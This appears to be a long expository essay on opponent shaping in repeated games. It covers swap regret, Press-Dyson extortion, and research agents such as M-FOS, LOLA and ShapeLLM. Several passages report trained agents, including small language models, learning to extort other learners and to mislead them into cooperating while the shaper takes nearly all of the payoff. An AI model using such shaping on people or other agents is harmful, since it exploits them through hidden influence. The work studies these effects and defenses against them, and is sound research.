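Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner from ordinary no-regret learners. It runs one copy of an ordinary learner for each action, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the combined learner was likely to play that action. When the combined learner starts playing Right in the Up-Down game, the copy for Right has hardly any old data. After a few rounds of Down, Mid looks better in that copy's data, so the copy switches to Mid almost at once.

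Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the learner has only two actions. The only extra swap is exchanging both actions for each other, and its gain is the sum of the gains from changing each one separately. With more actions, low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that if an algorithm can accumulate a total swap regret of R, there is a game in which an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by a total of R/2.

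This protection can take a very long time to work. Hartline's proof limits the shaper's excess to a constant times the learner's swap regret, but the constant depends on the game and can be enormous. In one of Hartline's examples, both players get 0 if the shaper plays Down. If the shaper plays Up and the learner plays Left, the shaper gets 1 and the learner gets 0. If the learner plays Right instead, the shaper gets 0 and the learner gets a tiny amount, say 0.01. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the shaper might play Up.

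But a learner that loses only 0.01 by playing Left is slow to stop. Suppose it uses exponential weights with Hartline's step size for 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. A shaper that always plays Up will average about 0.40 a round. Over a million rounds, with the step size for that length, the shaper will average about 0.08. In both cases the shaper's gain is 100 times the learner's loss, and the learner counts as non-manipulable because it has only two actions.

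A learner with more actions also takes longer to become protected. Older methods need at least about as many rounds as there are actions. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) greatly reduced this dependence, but their algorithms need exponentially more rounds as the tolerated regret shrinks. Both papers also prove lower bounds, which suggest that learners with a huge number of actions can't entirely avoid this growth.

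### Private information, sequences of moves and budgets

In a *Bayesian game*, a player has private information, such as how much an item is worth to it this round. The pricing example shows that in such a game, a buyer can have low swap regret for each value separately and the seller can still gain more than its Stackelberg value. When the item was worth 1/2, the buyer always bid 1 and broke even, so never bidding would have been no better. The buyer had no swap regret at the other two values either. The seller averaged 1/3, and its Stackelberg value was 1/4.

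We can see the buyer's mistake only by comparing its behavior across different item values. When the item was worth 1/2, the buyer would have done better to act as it did when the item was worth 1/4, which meant it stopped bidding a third of the way through the second half. Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that makes this kind of comparison. Against a buyer using it, the seller can't do better in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

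Mansour and colleagues generalized the idea by comparing complete plans, each of which specifies what to do for every value. This is difficult because there can be a great many plans. Ten possible bids and five possible values already give 100,000. The same problem arises in *extensive-form games* such as poker, where players make several moves in sequence and a plan has to cover every situation that might come up.

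In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found a version of swap regret that is both necessary and sufficient for protection in these games, and gave a reasonably fast algorithm that keeps it low. But calculating this regret from a record of past play is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. An owner may therefore be able to install a safe learner but struggle to tell from past play how exposed a previous one was.

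Budgets create another difficulty, because a learner that must decide whether to spend now or save for later can't guarantee low regret against every opponent. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) designed an algorithm that still prevents any opponent from gaining more than a budget-adjusted version of the Stackelberg value. They also found that protection from manipulation no longer ensures good learning, since a budgeted learner can be impossible to manipulate and still do badly against an opponent who plays the same mixed strategy every round.

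### Is the technical line also a moral one?

A leader can badly hurt a follower without manipulating it in the technical sense. Going straight in Chicken and moving first in the quantity market both do this, but they are fixed commitments, so they earn the leader no more than its Stackelberg value. The same is true of extortion with a fixed strategy, as in case C.

A shaper can also manipulate a learner in the technical sense and leave it better off. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) studied an employer who pays a mean-based worker a share of what the worker produces. They proved that it is optimal for the employer to offer one fixed share for part of the time and then pay nothing. In their opening example, this raises the employer's payoff from 1/3 to 5/12 a round and leaves the worker with 0. Two different shares, if kept fixed throughout,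 would each have given the employer 1/3, but the worker would have received 1/6 under one and 0 under the other.

But they also proved that both sides can gain in a wide range of cases. Suppose a worker can idle or work at one of three levels, producing 10, 16 or 32 at a personal cost of 1, 4 or 16. If the employer pays a fixed share of output, the best share for the employer is 10%, just enough to get the worker to work at the lowest level. The employer then gets 9 a round and the worker gets 0. If the employer instead pays slightly over 75% for two-thirds of the time and then nothing, the worker works at the highest level while the pay lasts. It then works unpaid at the middle level until the end because of the good record from the paid rounds. The employer averages about 10.7 a round and the worker about 4.

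The last third of this plan looks like plain exploitation, and a worker without swap regret would have stopped working soon after the pay stopped. But the employer could then have done no better than the 10% share, and the worker would have ended up with 0 instead of 4. Guruganesh and colleagues note the same paradox in their own example, where a better algorithm leaves the worker worse off.

The verdict can also depend on what counts as one action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best commitment is to defect, so Alice's Stackelberg value is −2. Her tit-for-tat earns her −1, so by that standard it manipulates Bob, even though it benefits him just as much. But Bob chooses a strategy for the whole repeated game, so we could let Alice commit to one as well. She could then get almost −0.5 through extortion, by cooperating slightly more than half the time after he cooperates and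 never after he defects. False trust (case D) earned her only −0.9, so by this standard it isn't manipulation, although it counts as manipulation under most of the philosophical accounts.

The technical definition picks out something that matters morally. If a shaper lastingly beats the Stackelberg value, the learner must have lasting swap regret, so it keeps making a mistake it could find in its own record. This fits Noggle's later view that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The shaper's gain also tends to depend on the learner not knowing what the shaper will do. If the shaper announced its plan in the Up-Down game and stuck to it, a learner that understood the plan would play Left in the first half and Mid in the second, and the shaper would average −1. So beating the Stackelberg value is fairly good evidence that the shaper took advantage of something the learner didn't understand,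 but weak evidence that the learner was harmed.

### Who should bear the burden of protection?

One response is that the learner's designer should have chosen a safer algorithm. Algorithms with low swap regret are well known and take little compute in small games. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) also supports this choice. It shows that in some games, a designer can replace exponential weights with an algorithm that does at least as well against every opponent that responds optimally to it, and much better against some. No algorithm improves in this way on a no-swap-regret algorithm.

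Low swap regret isn't the right choice for everyone, however. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider found infinitely many algorithms that no other algorithm outperforms against every opponent, and none of them is best overall. A designer who expected to deal with the employer above would have good reason to prefer the manipulable worker.

A single designer can't always prevent manipulation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* describes sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows more than any of them and may set rules to take some of their profits. Even if every seller runs an algorithm without swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. The sellers can prevent this by coordinating their algorithms, but the algorithms must then compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and no one knows a fast general method for this. The simplest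 alternative is to share secret random numbers, but the sellers may be unwilling to do this or, as competitors, not allowed to.

Hindsight also makes it easy to blame the designer. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer who keeps paying more than an item is worth looks irrational, but they point out that we know the price will stay high only because we know how the example works. The buyer can't tell whether a run of high prices is permanent or a passing anomaly, and a learner that reacted to every bad week would have other problems.

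A more basic objection is that being exploitable doesn't give anyone permission to exploit you. Someone who leaves their front door unlocked may be careless, but walking in to steal is still burglary. Similarly, the designer can be at fault for carelessness and the shaper for exploiting it.

The comparison with burglary assumes part of what it needs to prove, though. Burglary is wrong whether or not the door is locked, but taking advantage of a rival's weak strategy is often the point of a competition. A chess player who notices that an opponent always falls for the same trap can fairly set it again. The objection therefore needs some other evidence that the shaper did wrong, such as a false promise or serious harm. A poor choice of algorithm wouldn't excuse that wrong, but if the shaper did nothing of the kind, the learner's owner has probably just lost the competition.

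How much we can expect of the designer also depends on who it is dealing with. Two trading firms with similar skills and information can reasonably leave each other to protect their own interests. A small seller has a stronger complaint against a marketplace that holds data on all its rivals, especially if the marketplace supplied the seller's algorithm. Hartline notes that many marketplaces do offer algorithms to their participants. If a marketplace recommended a mean-based bidder and then profited from its weakness, it could hardly blame the seller for choosing it.

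A learner sometimes has simpler defenses than a new algorithm. The employer's plan depends on knowing when the relationship will end, because the employer has to stop paying at the right time. Guruganesh and colleagues found that uncertainty about the end date sharply reduces what the employer can gain over the best fixed contract, so a worker might protect itself just by keeping the date uncertain. The shaper can also hold back, giving up only what it would gain above its Stackelberg value.

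## Extortion: shaping that exploits the learner

A shaper that never takes more than its Stackelberg value can still leave the learner with very little. Alice did this in case C, where she gained three times as much as Bob. Her strategy belongs to a family that Press and Dyson called extortionate in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012).

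The discovery surprised many people, who had concluded from Axelrod's tournaments that fair strategies like tit-for-tat do best. Press and Dyson (2012) describe how it began in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, an online discussion of the result. Press had written a program to search for stable strategies, and it kept crashing. The program worked only if a player's strategy always affected that player's own score, but at some points the other player alone determined it.

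### How extortion works

An extortioner holds its own gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the other player's gain:

Alice's payoff − P = χ × (Bob's payoff − P)

P is the payoff for mutual defection, which is −2 here, and χ is the *extortion factor*. Bob's choices affect the size of the two gains but not the ratio between them.

Some simple arithmetic shows how Alice can enforce this without Bob's agreement. Suppose that over a long run, Alice cooperates in a share a of the rounds and Bob in a share b. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so compared with mutual defection, Alice gains 2b − a and Bob gains 2a − b. If Alice cooperates with probability r after Bob cooperates and never after he defects, then a = rb, whatever pattern Bob's moves follow. This gives

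Alice's gain = (2 − r)b

Bob's gain = (2r − 1)b

The ratio of the two gains depends only on r. In case C, r is 5/7, so Alice gains 9/7 × b and Bob gains 3/7 × b, an extortion factor of 3. If Bob always cooperates, Alice gets −0.71 and Bob gets −1.57. If he cooperates half the time, they get −1.36 and −1.79, and if he never cooperates, both get −2. Bob's payoff rises steadily with b, so a naive learner in his position learns to cooperate fully.

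Press and Dyson proved that Bob can't escape the fixed ratio by remembering more rounds or changing strategy quickly. They also simulated learners that gradually adjusted their strategies, in various ways, to raise their own payoffs against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. Every learner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum payoff, although Press and Dyson didn't prove that this must always happen.

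Alice can't raise the factor without limit, because Bob needs some reason to cooperate. With a factor of 10, r is 4/7, and full cooperation gives Alice −0.57 and Bob −1.86. Bob's slope is a third of what it was with a factor of 3, so he takes longer to learn to cooperate. As the factor grows, Alice's best payoff approaches −0.5 and Bob's approaches −2. A factor of 1 gives r = 1, which is tit-for-tat.

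Press and Dyson's advice to the extortioner depends on whether the other player has a *theory of mind*, by which they mean that he realises she could change her strategy in response to him. If he doesn't, she can fix her strategy and stop paying attention to the game. If he does, the two are playing an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. She should then watch for signs that he is refusing, and she may have to lower the factor, perhaps all the way to 1.

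### M-FOS finds extortion, then something worse

M-FOS learned extortion by trial and error, without being given the strategy. The researchers hadn't expected this, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the other was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the ones that score best. Their main results give whichever version did better, and an appendix gives both. The table shows how a naive learner did with different partners over 100 updates:

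| Naive learner's partner | Partner's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| M-FOS, PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |

The payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds with either version of M-FOS. The genetic version cooperated in about 63% of rounds and the PPO version in about 40%. As a result, the learner ended up better off with the genetic version than it would have been with another naive learner, but worse off with the PPO version than if it had always defected.

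Fixed extortion can't push a learner's payoff below −2 in this game, so M-FOS must have done something else. Lu and colleagues plotted its play against a naive learner and found two phases. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough. It then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection, and the learner's strategy swung back and forth in response.

The simplified Bob from earlier, who cooperates with the same probability b in every round, illustrates why this works. Suppose b is close to 1. An episode of extortion with a factor of 3 gives Bob a slope of +3/7, and an episode of pure defection gives him −1. Seven episodes of extortion therefore cancel out three of defection, so Bob keeps cooperating even though he gains nothing from it on average. Over the ten episodes, Alice averages −0.5 and Bob averages −2. M-FOS's learner did slightly worse than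 this. Lu and colleagues suspect that M-FOS exploited the fact that a single update doesn't take the learner all the way to its best reply.

M-FOS's average of −0.51 is no more than a leader could get by committing to one strategy for the whole repeated game. By that standard, the average doesn't show manipulation in the technical sense, even though the learner ended up with less than it could have guaranteed itself. (The average does include the early episodes, when M-FOS was still building up the learner's cooperation.)

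Lu and colleagues tested whether M-FOS needed a slow-learning opponent by pairing it with one that saw M-FOS's next strategy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, which is what a fixed extortioner with a factor of 3 gets from a player who always cooperates. The payoffs available to the opponent also lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under extortion.

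M-FOS could also exploit more sophisticated learners, but less reliably. With the genetic algorithm, it averaged −0.73 against LOLA, which got −2.09. With PPO, M-FOS got −1.03 and LOLA got −1.02. The PPO version was trained only to raise its own payoff, and the result was nearly even because it failed to find a strategy that would have scored higher. A third opponent learned a good opening strategy in advance, usually close to tit-for-tat, and then updated naively. It got −1.86 against the genetic version of M-FOS, which got −0.67. Two M-FOS agents trained against each other, by contrast, averaged −1.01.

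In the Coin Game, each player and each coin is red or blue. A player gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. M-FOS scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.62. Two ordinary learners scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. M-FOS and the learner it exploited had a combined score of 19.64, more than twice the 8.50 for two ordinary learners, so exploitation raised the total while making the learner far worse off. The learner increasingly picked up coins of its own colour, which did not lower M-FOS's score.

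### Exploiting language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues found that language models can exploit each other in the same way. Their method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaper a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. The shaper and the learner were both copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, and each made its move by producing a single letter. The researchers trained both with PPO, then had each trained pair play 100 games of 20 rounds.

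In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. When a shaper played against a learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner averaged 0.10. No fixed extortion strategy could do this well, because its payoff would stay below 3.67 even with an enormous extortion factor.

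The shaper went through three stages in training. It cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. Next, it held its cooperation steady, which kept the learner cooperating. Finally, it slowly reduced its cooperation until it was taking nearly everything.

The learner could have scored at least 1 a round by going back to defecting, so it is somewhat puzzling that it didn't. This may be because it almost always cooperated, so its training data contained few examples of defection scoring higher. The scores also come from games played after training, so they don't show how long the shaper could have kept exploiting a learner that continued to update.

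Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested learners that were less cooperative at the start. They did this by changing the letters that stood for the two actions, since the model already preferred some letters to others. The learners began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time:

| Learner's initial cooperation | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 3.99 | 0.01 |
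| About 50% | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| About 25% | 3.98 | 0.07 |

The shaper cooperated for longer with the learners that started out defecting, and cut back only once they were cooperating. Their initial defection therefore delayed the exploitation but hardly reduced it.

To check whether the shaper won simply because it had more information, they also gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. Both players still ended with 1, so the shaper's advantage seems to come from following the learner across several updates and training on the combined payoff.

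In *matching pennies*, each player picks heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Two ordinary language-model learners averaged about 0, but a shaper averaged 0.99 against a learner, so it must have predicted almost every move. M-FOS averaged only 0.20 against a naive learner in the same game. A no-regret learner couldn't keep losing like this in a constant-sum game, but these language models' training evidently didn't protect them.

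These experiments used one very small model and games with two actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that models that can talk to each other could signal their intentions or negotiate, which might make shaping easier or harder.

### Exploitation and manipulation

Exploitation and manipulation often occur together. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* says that Press and Dyson's strategies allow "the manipulation and extortion of opponents". But exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, which in these games usually means taking an unfair share of the payoffs. Manipulation is a way of influencing someone, and the outcome may be fair or unfair.

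Exploitation doesn't require manipulation, since Alice could extort a Bob who fully understood her terms and knew that they were final.

Press and Dyson also discovered a strategy that shows how manipulation could occur without exploitation. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability q after Bob defects and q + 1/2 after he cooperates. Each time Bob cooperates, he loses 1 and gains an average of 1 in return, so his payoff is −2 + 2q whatever he does. By choosing q between 0 and 1/2, Alice can set his payoff anywhere from −2 to −1.

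Alice can then slowly raise and lower Bob's payoff to reward anything she likes. Press and Dyson suggest that she could make it depend on some arbitrary property of his last 1,000 moves. They call this "spoofing" a fitness landscape, meaning that she gives the learner a false picture of which behaviour is worth adopting. In the online discussion, Press compares this to laboratory experiments in which biologists keep adjusting an environment so that microbes evolve in unnatural ways. Alice could train Bob into a pointless habit and still leave both of them with −1 a round. Bob might well object to how she influenced him, even though he would have no complaint about his share.

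Payoffs can therefore be evidence of exploitation, but they can't establish manipulation on their own. The clearest cases of exploitation are the learner that scored −2.14 against M-FOS and the language model that scored 0.10. Both did worse than they would have with another ordinary learner, under steady cooperation, or by always defecting. The learner that scored −1.69 is a weaker case. It did better than the −1.98 of two naive learners, but much worse than its partner in a game where both could have scored −1.

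Matching pennies is different because one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the aim is to outguess the opponent. The shaper's score of 0.99 shows that the learner was easy to predict. It would be strange to call that an unfair share unless someone had misled the learner's owner about what kind of game it was.

The best evidence of manipulation is the order of M-FOS's moves against the naive learner. M-FOS got the learner to cooperate by reciprocating, defected on it, and then made cooperation rewarding again before the learner had fully adjusted. This is like case D, false trust, repeated many times. The three stages of ShapeLLM's training follow a similar pattern. Whether either network planned this is a separate question. The influence worked only because the learner's updates lagged behind the shaper's changes.

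M-FOS's score of −0.71 against the best-responding opponent is better evidence of exploitation than of manipulation. That opponent had access to what M-FOS would play next, so M-FOS couldn't surprise it by switching strategies. But the opponent couldn't account for whether refusing for a while would bring better terms later, so on some accounts M-FOS may still have manipulated it.

The same questions arise when the learner's weights never change. The agent that learned to steer the frozen sequence model of Weis and colleagues did so by extorting it. (When two such extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.)

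### Resisting extortion

An extortioner only ensures that it does at least as well as the other player, and both may do badly. Two extortioners who each repay less than they receive end up in mutual defection, with −2 each. Descriptions of the discovery can suggest more than this. In the online discussion, the writer William Poundstone summed it up by saying that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all", and the title of Press and Dyson's paper claims that these strategies "dominate" a certain kind of opponent.

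In the same discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that if extortion succeeds and spreads through a population, extortioners increasingly meet each other and gain nothing. Dyson himself pointed to a tournament in which an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score.

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, found strategies that make extortion unprofitable even between two players. An extortioner earns less against these strategies, which they call *unbending*, the higher it sets its extortion factor. An extortioner that wants the highest payoff should therefore lower its factor to 1 and play fairly.

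One unbending strategy is a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Suppose Bob always cooperates after Alice cooperates, and also cooperates one time in five after she defects. If Alice uses her strategy from case C, Bob ends up cooperating in 47% of rounds and Alice in 33%, which gives her −1.4 and him −1.8. The table compares this with a Bob who gives in and always cooperates:

| Extortion factor | Alice, if Bob gives in | Bob, if he gives in | Alice, if Bob is unbending | Bob, if he is unbending |
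|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.33 | −1.67 |
| 3 | −0.71 | −1.57 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| 10 | −0.57 | −1.86 | −1.47 | −1.95 |

Bob gets less than Alice in every row but the first, so he resists extortion without winning the match. By being unbending, he changes her incentive, so that she loses by raising the factor instead of gaining as she would if he gave in. Ordinary tit-for-tat is harsher and leads both players into mutual defection against any factor above 1, so Bob does better by forgiving some defections.

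This fixed strategy would also defeat the trick that M-FOS used. Bob's overall rate of cooperation depends only on how often Alice cooperates, so her long-run payoff is −1.6 plus 0.6 times the share of rounds in which she cooperates. She can't do better than −1 by alternating between extortion and defection, because Bob doesn't update his strategy in response.

But an owner who fixes Bob's strategy to protect him is betting that the other player will adapt. If Alice never changes her strategy, an unbending Bob gets −1.8 instead of the −1.57 he could have had by giving in. If she always defects, he gets −2.2.

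Press and Dyson studied a fixed extortioner and an adapting partner, while Chen and Fu mostly studied a fixed partner and an adapting extortioner. Much of the disagreement about whether extortion dominates therefore depends on which player adapts, since the unbending player in effect shapes the other. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes unbending strategies as ways to "train" the other player, who ends up playing a generous form of tit-for-tat or cooperating fully. Unlike extortion, this kind of steering leads to an equal split.

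Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds. They found that an unbending player could learn quickly and still bring about fair cooperation, as long as it stayed partly unbending. But some unbending strategies are less reliable, because a partner that starts out too uncooperative may settle into permanent defection against them.

In larger populations, selection can favour players who resist extortion, even if they lose every match against an extortioner. Chen and Fu give an example with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. An unbending player gets 1.5 against an extortioner, who gets 2. But two unbending players get 3 each, while two extortioners get 1 each. Selection favours the extortioner in a population of two, but favours the unbending player in a population of three or more. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress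 extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports a similar result for spatially structured populations, where unbending players limited the spread of extortion however large the extortion factor was.

Such a strategy may be hard to use in practice. Chen and Fu acknowledge that a player may not recognise extortion by an unfamiliar partner in time, and that even one who does may give up resisting too soon. People do often refuse extortionate terms, even when refusing leaves them worse off. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS, the artificial agents that M-FOS played against didn't learn to punish it in this way, with the possible exception of other M-FOS agents.

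The article suggests that agents could instead detect extortion and either refuse to deal with the extortioner or report the extortion to a trusted authority. It also considers training learners against M-FOS to make them harder to extort, but warns that this could become an arms race in computing power. Anyone who could not afford the most capable learners would remain easy to exploit.

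## Cooperation: shaping that benefits both players

The methods that produce extortion can also lead self-interested learners to cooperate. The earliest evidence came from LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues paired with naive learners and with itself in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the row agent's first:

| | Paired with a naive learner | Paired with LOLA |
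|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A naive learner's payoff was 0.45 higher with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner. LOLA's payoff was higher still, but the extortion was much milder than in case C. The payoffs imply that the learner cooperated about 63% of the time and LOLA about 55%, which gives an extortion factor of roughly 1.6.

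The table is also a small version of Clifton and Riché's learning game, in which owners choose learning algorithms for their agents. Switching from naive learning to LOLA gains an owner 0.71 if the other agent is naive and 0.50 if it uses LOLA. Two self-interested owners would therefore both choose LOLA, and both would be better off than if both had chosen naive learning. A LOLA agent does better with another LOLA agent than with a naive learner it can take advantage of. M-FOS, by contrast, scored more against naive learners than against other M-FOS agents.

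Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent's owner would gain by switching to second-order LOLA, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. Second-order LOLA scored −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, worse than the −1.04 of two ordinary LOLA agents, so the owner had no reason to switch. The researchers left open whether a broader search could find a way to exploit LOLA, and M-FOS later found one.

In the Coin Game, two LOLA agents chose coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took whatever they could reach. The figure fell to about 60% when the LOLA agents had to estimate each other's parameters from the moves they observed. Knowing a learner's parameters can therefore help another agent cooperate with it as well as exploit it.

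### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA agents' cooperation is puzzling because each agent assumes the other is a naive learner, and an agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it. Meulemans and colleagues investigated this by training shapers in stages, using the same prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to every payoff. Against naive learners, the shapers learned extortion, even if they started out always defecting. When the researchers then paired two of these extortioners and let them keep learning, both became cooperative.

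This happens because an extortioner still rewards cooperation, if stingily. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with Alice's strategy from case C, cooperating five times in seven after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. Together they get stuck in mutual defection. But if Alice sometimes cooperates after Bob defects, he repays her five times in seven. Each such move costs her 1 and brings back 10/7 on average, so her updates make her more forgiving. Bob's do the same. If both follow the slope of their own long-run payoff at the same speed, their strategies pass through these points:

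| Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Share of rounds each cooperates | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0% | 0% | −2 |
| 73% | 10% | 27% | −1.73 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | −1.5 |
| 91% | 27% | 74% | −1.26 |
| 100% | 29% | 100% | −1 |

As cooperation becomes more common, each player gains more by reciprocating it reliably. They end up playing a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, although neither ever gives weight to the other's payoff.

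Greedier extortioners can stop improving before they reach mutual cooperation. If both had started with an extortion factor of 10, they would have stopped when each cooperated in only about 16% of rounds. At that point, cooperating would have made the other player only 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, which is just enough to break even.

Meulemans and colleagues found that this process depended on naive learners. In mixed groups, playing against naive learners moved the shapers from defection to extortion, and playing against each other then moved them towards cooperation. Groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. Their members no longer saw anyone else learn, so they had no evidence that reciprocating could change a partner's strategy.

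LOLA gets a similar mixture of experience from a single partner. It imagines a naive learner that starts from the partner's current strategy and takes one step. The imagined learner still behaves much like the real partner after that step, so LOLA learns both to shape a learner and to deal with another shaper. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA agents look many steps ahead, the imagined learner became too different from the real partner and cooperation broke down. Looking 20 steps ahead produced a strategy that extorted a new naive learner but did badly against another agent of its own kind.

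Weis and colleagues reproduced this sequence with agents of a single type. Each agent is a sequence model that learns quickly within a game, from its context, and slowly across games, as training changes its weights. The agents trained against the mixture of fixed and learning opponents described earlier. Both training algorithms the researchers tested led to cooperation, in experiments with 10 random seeds. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other early in a game, which made both more cooperative later in that game.

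Two changes to the design each led to mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers told each model at the start of a game what kind of opponent it faced. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so each model trained only against another learner. Neither version gave the models an incentive to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves and adapt to it. Without that adaptation, neither model could do much to shape the other, and cooperation emerged only when each was open to the other's influence.

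The last step, from mutual extortion to cooperation, isn't fully reliable. Weis and colleagues trained pairs of extortioners with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and some pairs became cooperative and then fell back into defection. Agents trained with DUOS, the method of Lee and colleagues, cooperated with their copies in 99.8% of the final rounds, and behaved similarly with agents from separate DUOS training runs. But the training directly encouraged cooperation between copies by crediting them with the average of their payoffs when they played each other.

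### Shapers that gain from the learner's success

A more direct way to get cooperation is to raise the shaper's payoff for it. Garcia Segura and colleagues started with their ordinary prisoner's dilemma for language models, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3. They then raised the shaper's payoff for that outcome to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The change could represent a designer giving an agent a bonus for reaching the best joint result.

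Two ordinary learners with these payoffs still ended in mutual defection, scoring 1 each. When one of them was a shaper, the shaper averaged 5.88 and the learner averaged 2.86. The same method had left the learner with 0.10 in the ordinary game, so a small change in the shaper's goals turned one of the worst results for a learner into one of the best.

The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In a single round, such a shaper does better by cooperating whatever the learner does, so the learner can defect and receive a payoff of 4. A shaper rewarded this way can therefore be exploited unless it is also willing to withhold cooperation.

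Advantage Alignment has produced cooperation in larger groups, where every agent shapes the others. Duque and colleagues tested it in Commons Harvest Open, a game in which seven players gather apples from shared patches that they can permanently exhaust. Their best agent from ten training runs averaged 1.63 on a normalised scale of reward per player, higher than all the alternatives they tested, including agents trained to maximise the group's total reward. Because they selected the best run, the score is better evidence of what the method can achieve than of how it usually performs.

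*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors. Over a century, the companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, which benefits everyone. Companies and investors that used it ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including learners with an added incentive to favour green companies. They also spent less on reducing climate risk.

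The researchers first had to make the climate 70 times more responsive to this spending, because the original settings produced almost no conflict between private and common interests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about shaping in social dilemmas than about climate policy. Total wealth also doesn't measure how evenly the participants shared the gains.

### The argument from good outcomes

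These results suggest a simple defence of shaping. The learner ends up better off and would endorse the result if it could. If such influence isn't wrongful manipulation, the shaper has done nothing wrong.

Whether the learner is better off depends on the baseline, and mutual defection is a low one. A player can always secure −2 by defecting, so any terms that give it a reason to cooperate will leave it with more than −2. Even extortion with a factor of 10 leaves Bob 0.14 above that baseline. The naive learner that got −1.54 with LOLA did 0.46 better than under mutual defection, but 0.54 worse than it would have under steady cooperation.

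Meulemans and colleagues describe a harder case in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. Their shapers got naive learners to zap less and do more than half of the cleaning, but these learners still earned more than naive learners paired with the other kinds of agent in the experiment.

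This result is acceptable if a shaper only has to leave its partner better off, but it is open to objection if the shaper owes its partner a fair division, since two shapers in the same game shared the cleaning more evenly. The learner in the modified prisoner's dilemma meets both standards, because its payoff of 2.86 is close to the 3 it would get if both players always cooperated. The learner in the stag hunt, which averaged 3.96 out of 4, also meets both.

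The claim that the learner would endorse the result adds less than it seems to. In these games, shaping changes the learner's strategy but not its payoff for each outcome. If "endorse" means "score highly by its own payoffs", we still have to choose a baseline to compare that score with. A language model is different, because training may also change what it values. Its approval would then be poor evidence that the shaping was acceptable, because the shaping might have produced the approval along with the behaviour.

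Shaping can also distort the evidence behind an endorsement. The language model that scored 0.10 had probably seen few signs that defecting scored better, so its satisfaction would mean very little. An endorsement means more from an owner who knows what other terms the shaper could have offered and whose standards the shaper hasn't changed.

Even a well-informed person may endorse the result of an influence but not the method. Suppose a man keeps missing his train, and his flatmate secretly sets his watch ten minutes fast. He catches the train and is delighted. His flatmate still manipulated him, at least on the accounts based on trickery or hidden influence. The benefit might justify what she did, especially if nothing else had worked. But if she could have knocked on his door instead, he would have some reason to object.

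Good outcomes for the learner are better evidence against exploitation than against manipulation. A learner that does well compared with a demanding baseline hasn't received an unfair share, but the shaper may still have misled it. The benefit is a weaker excuse if the shaper could have achieved it more openly.

### Cooperation backed by the power to extort

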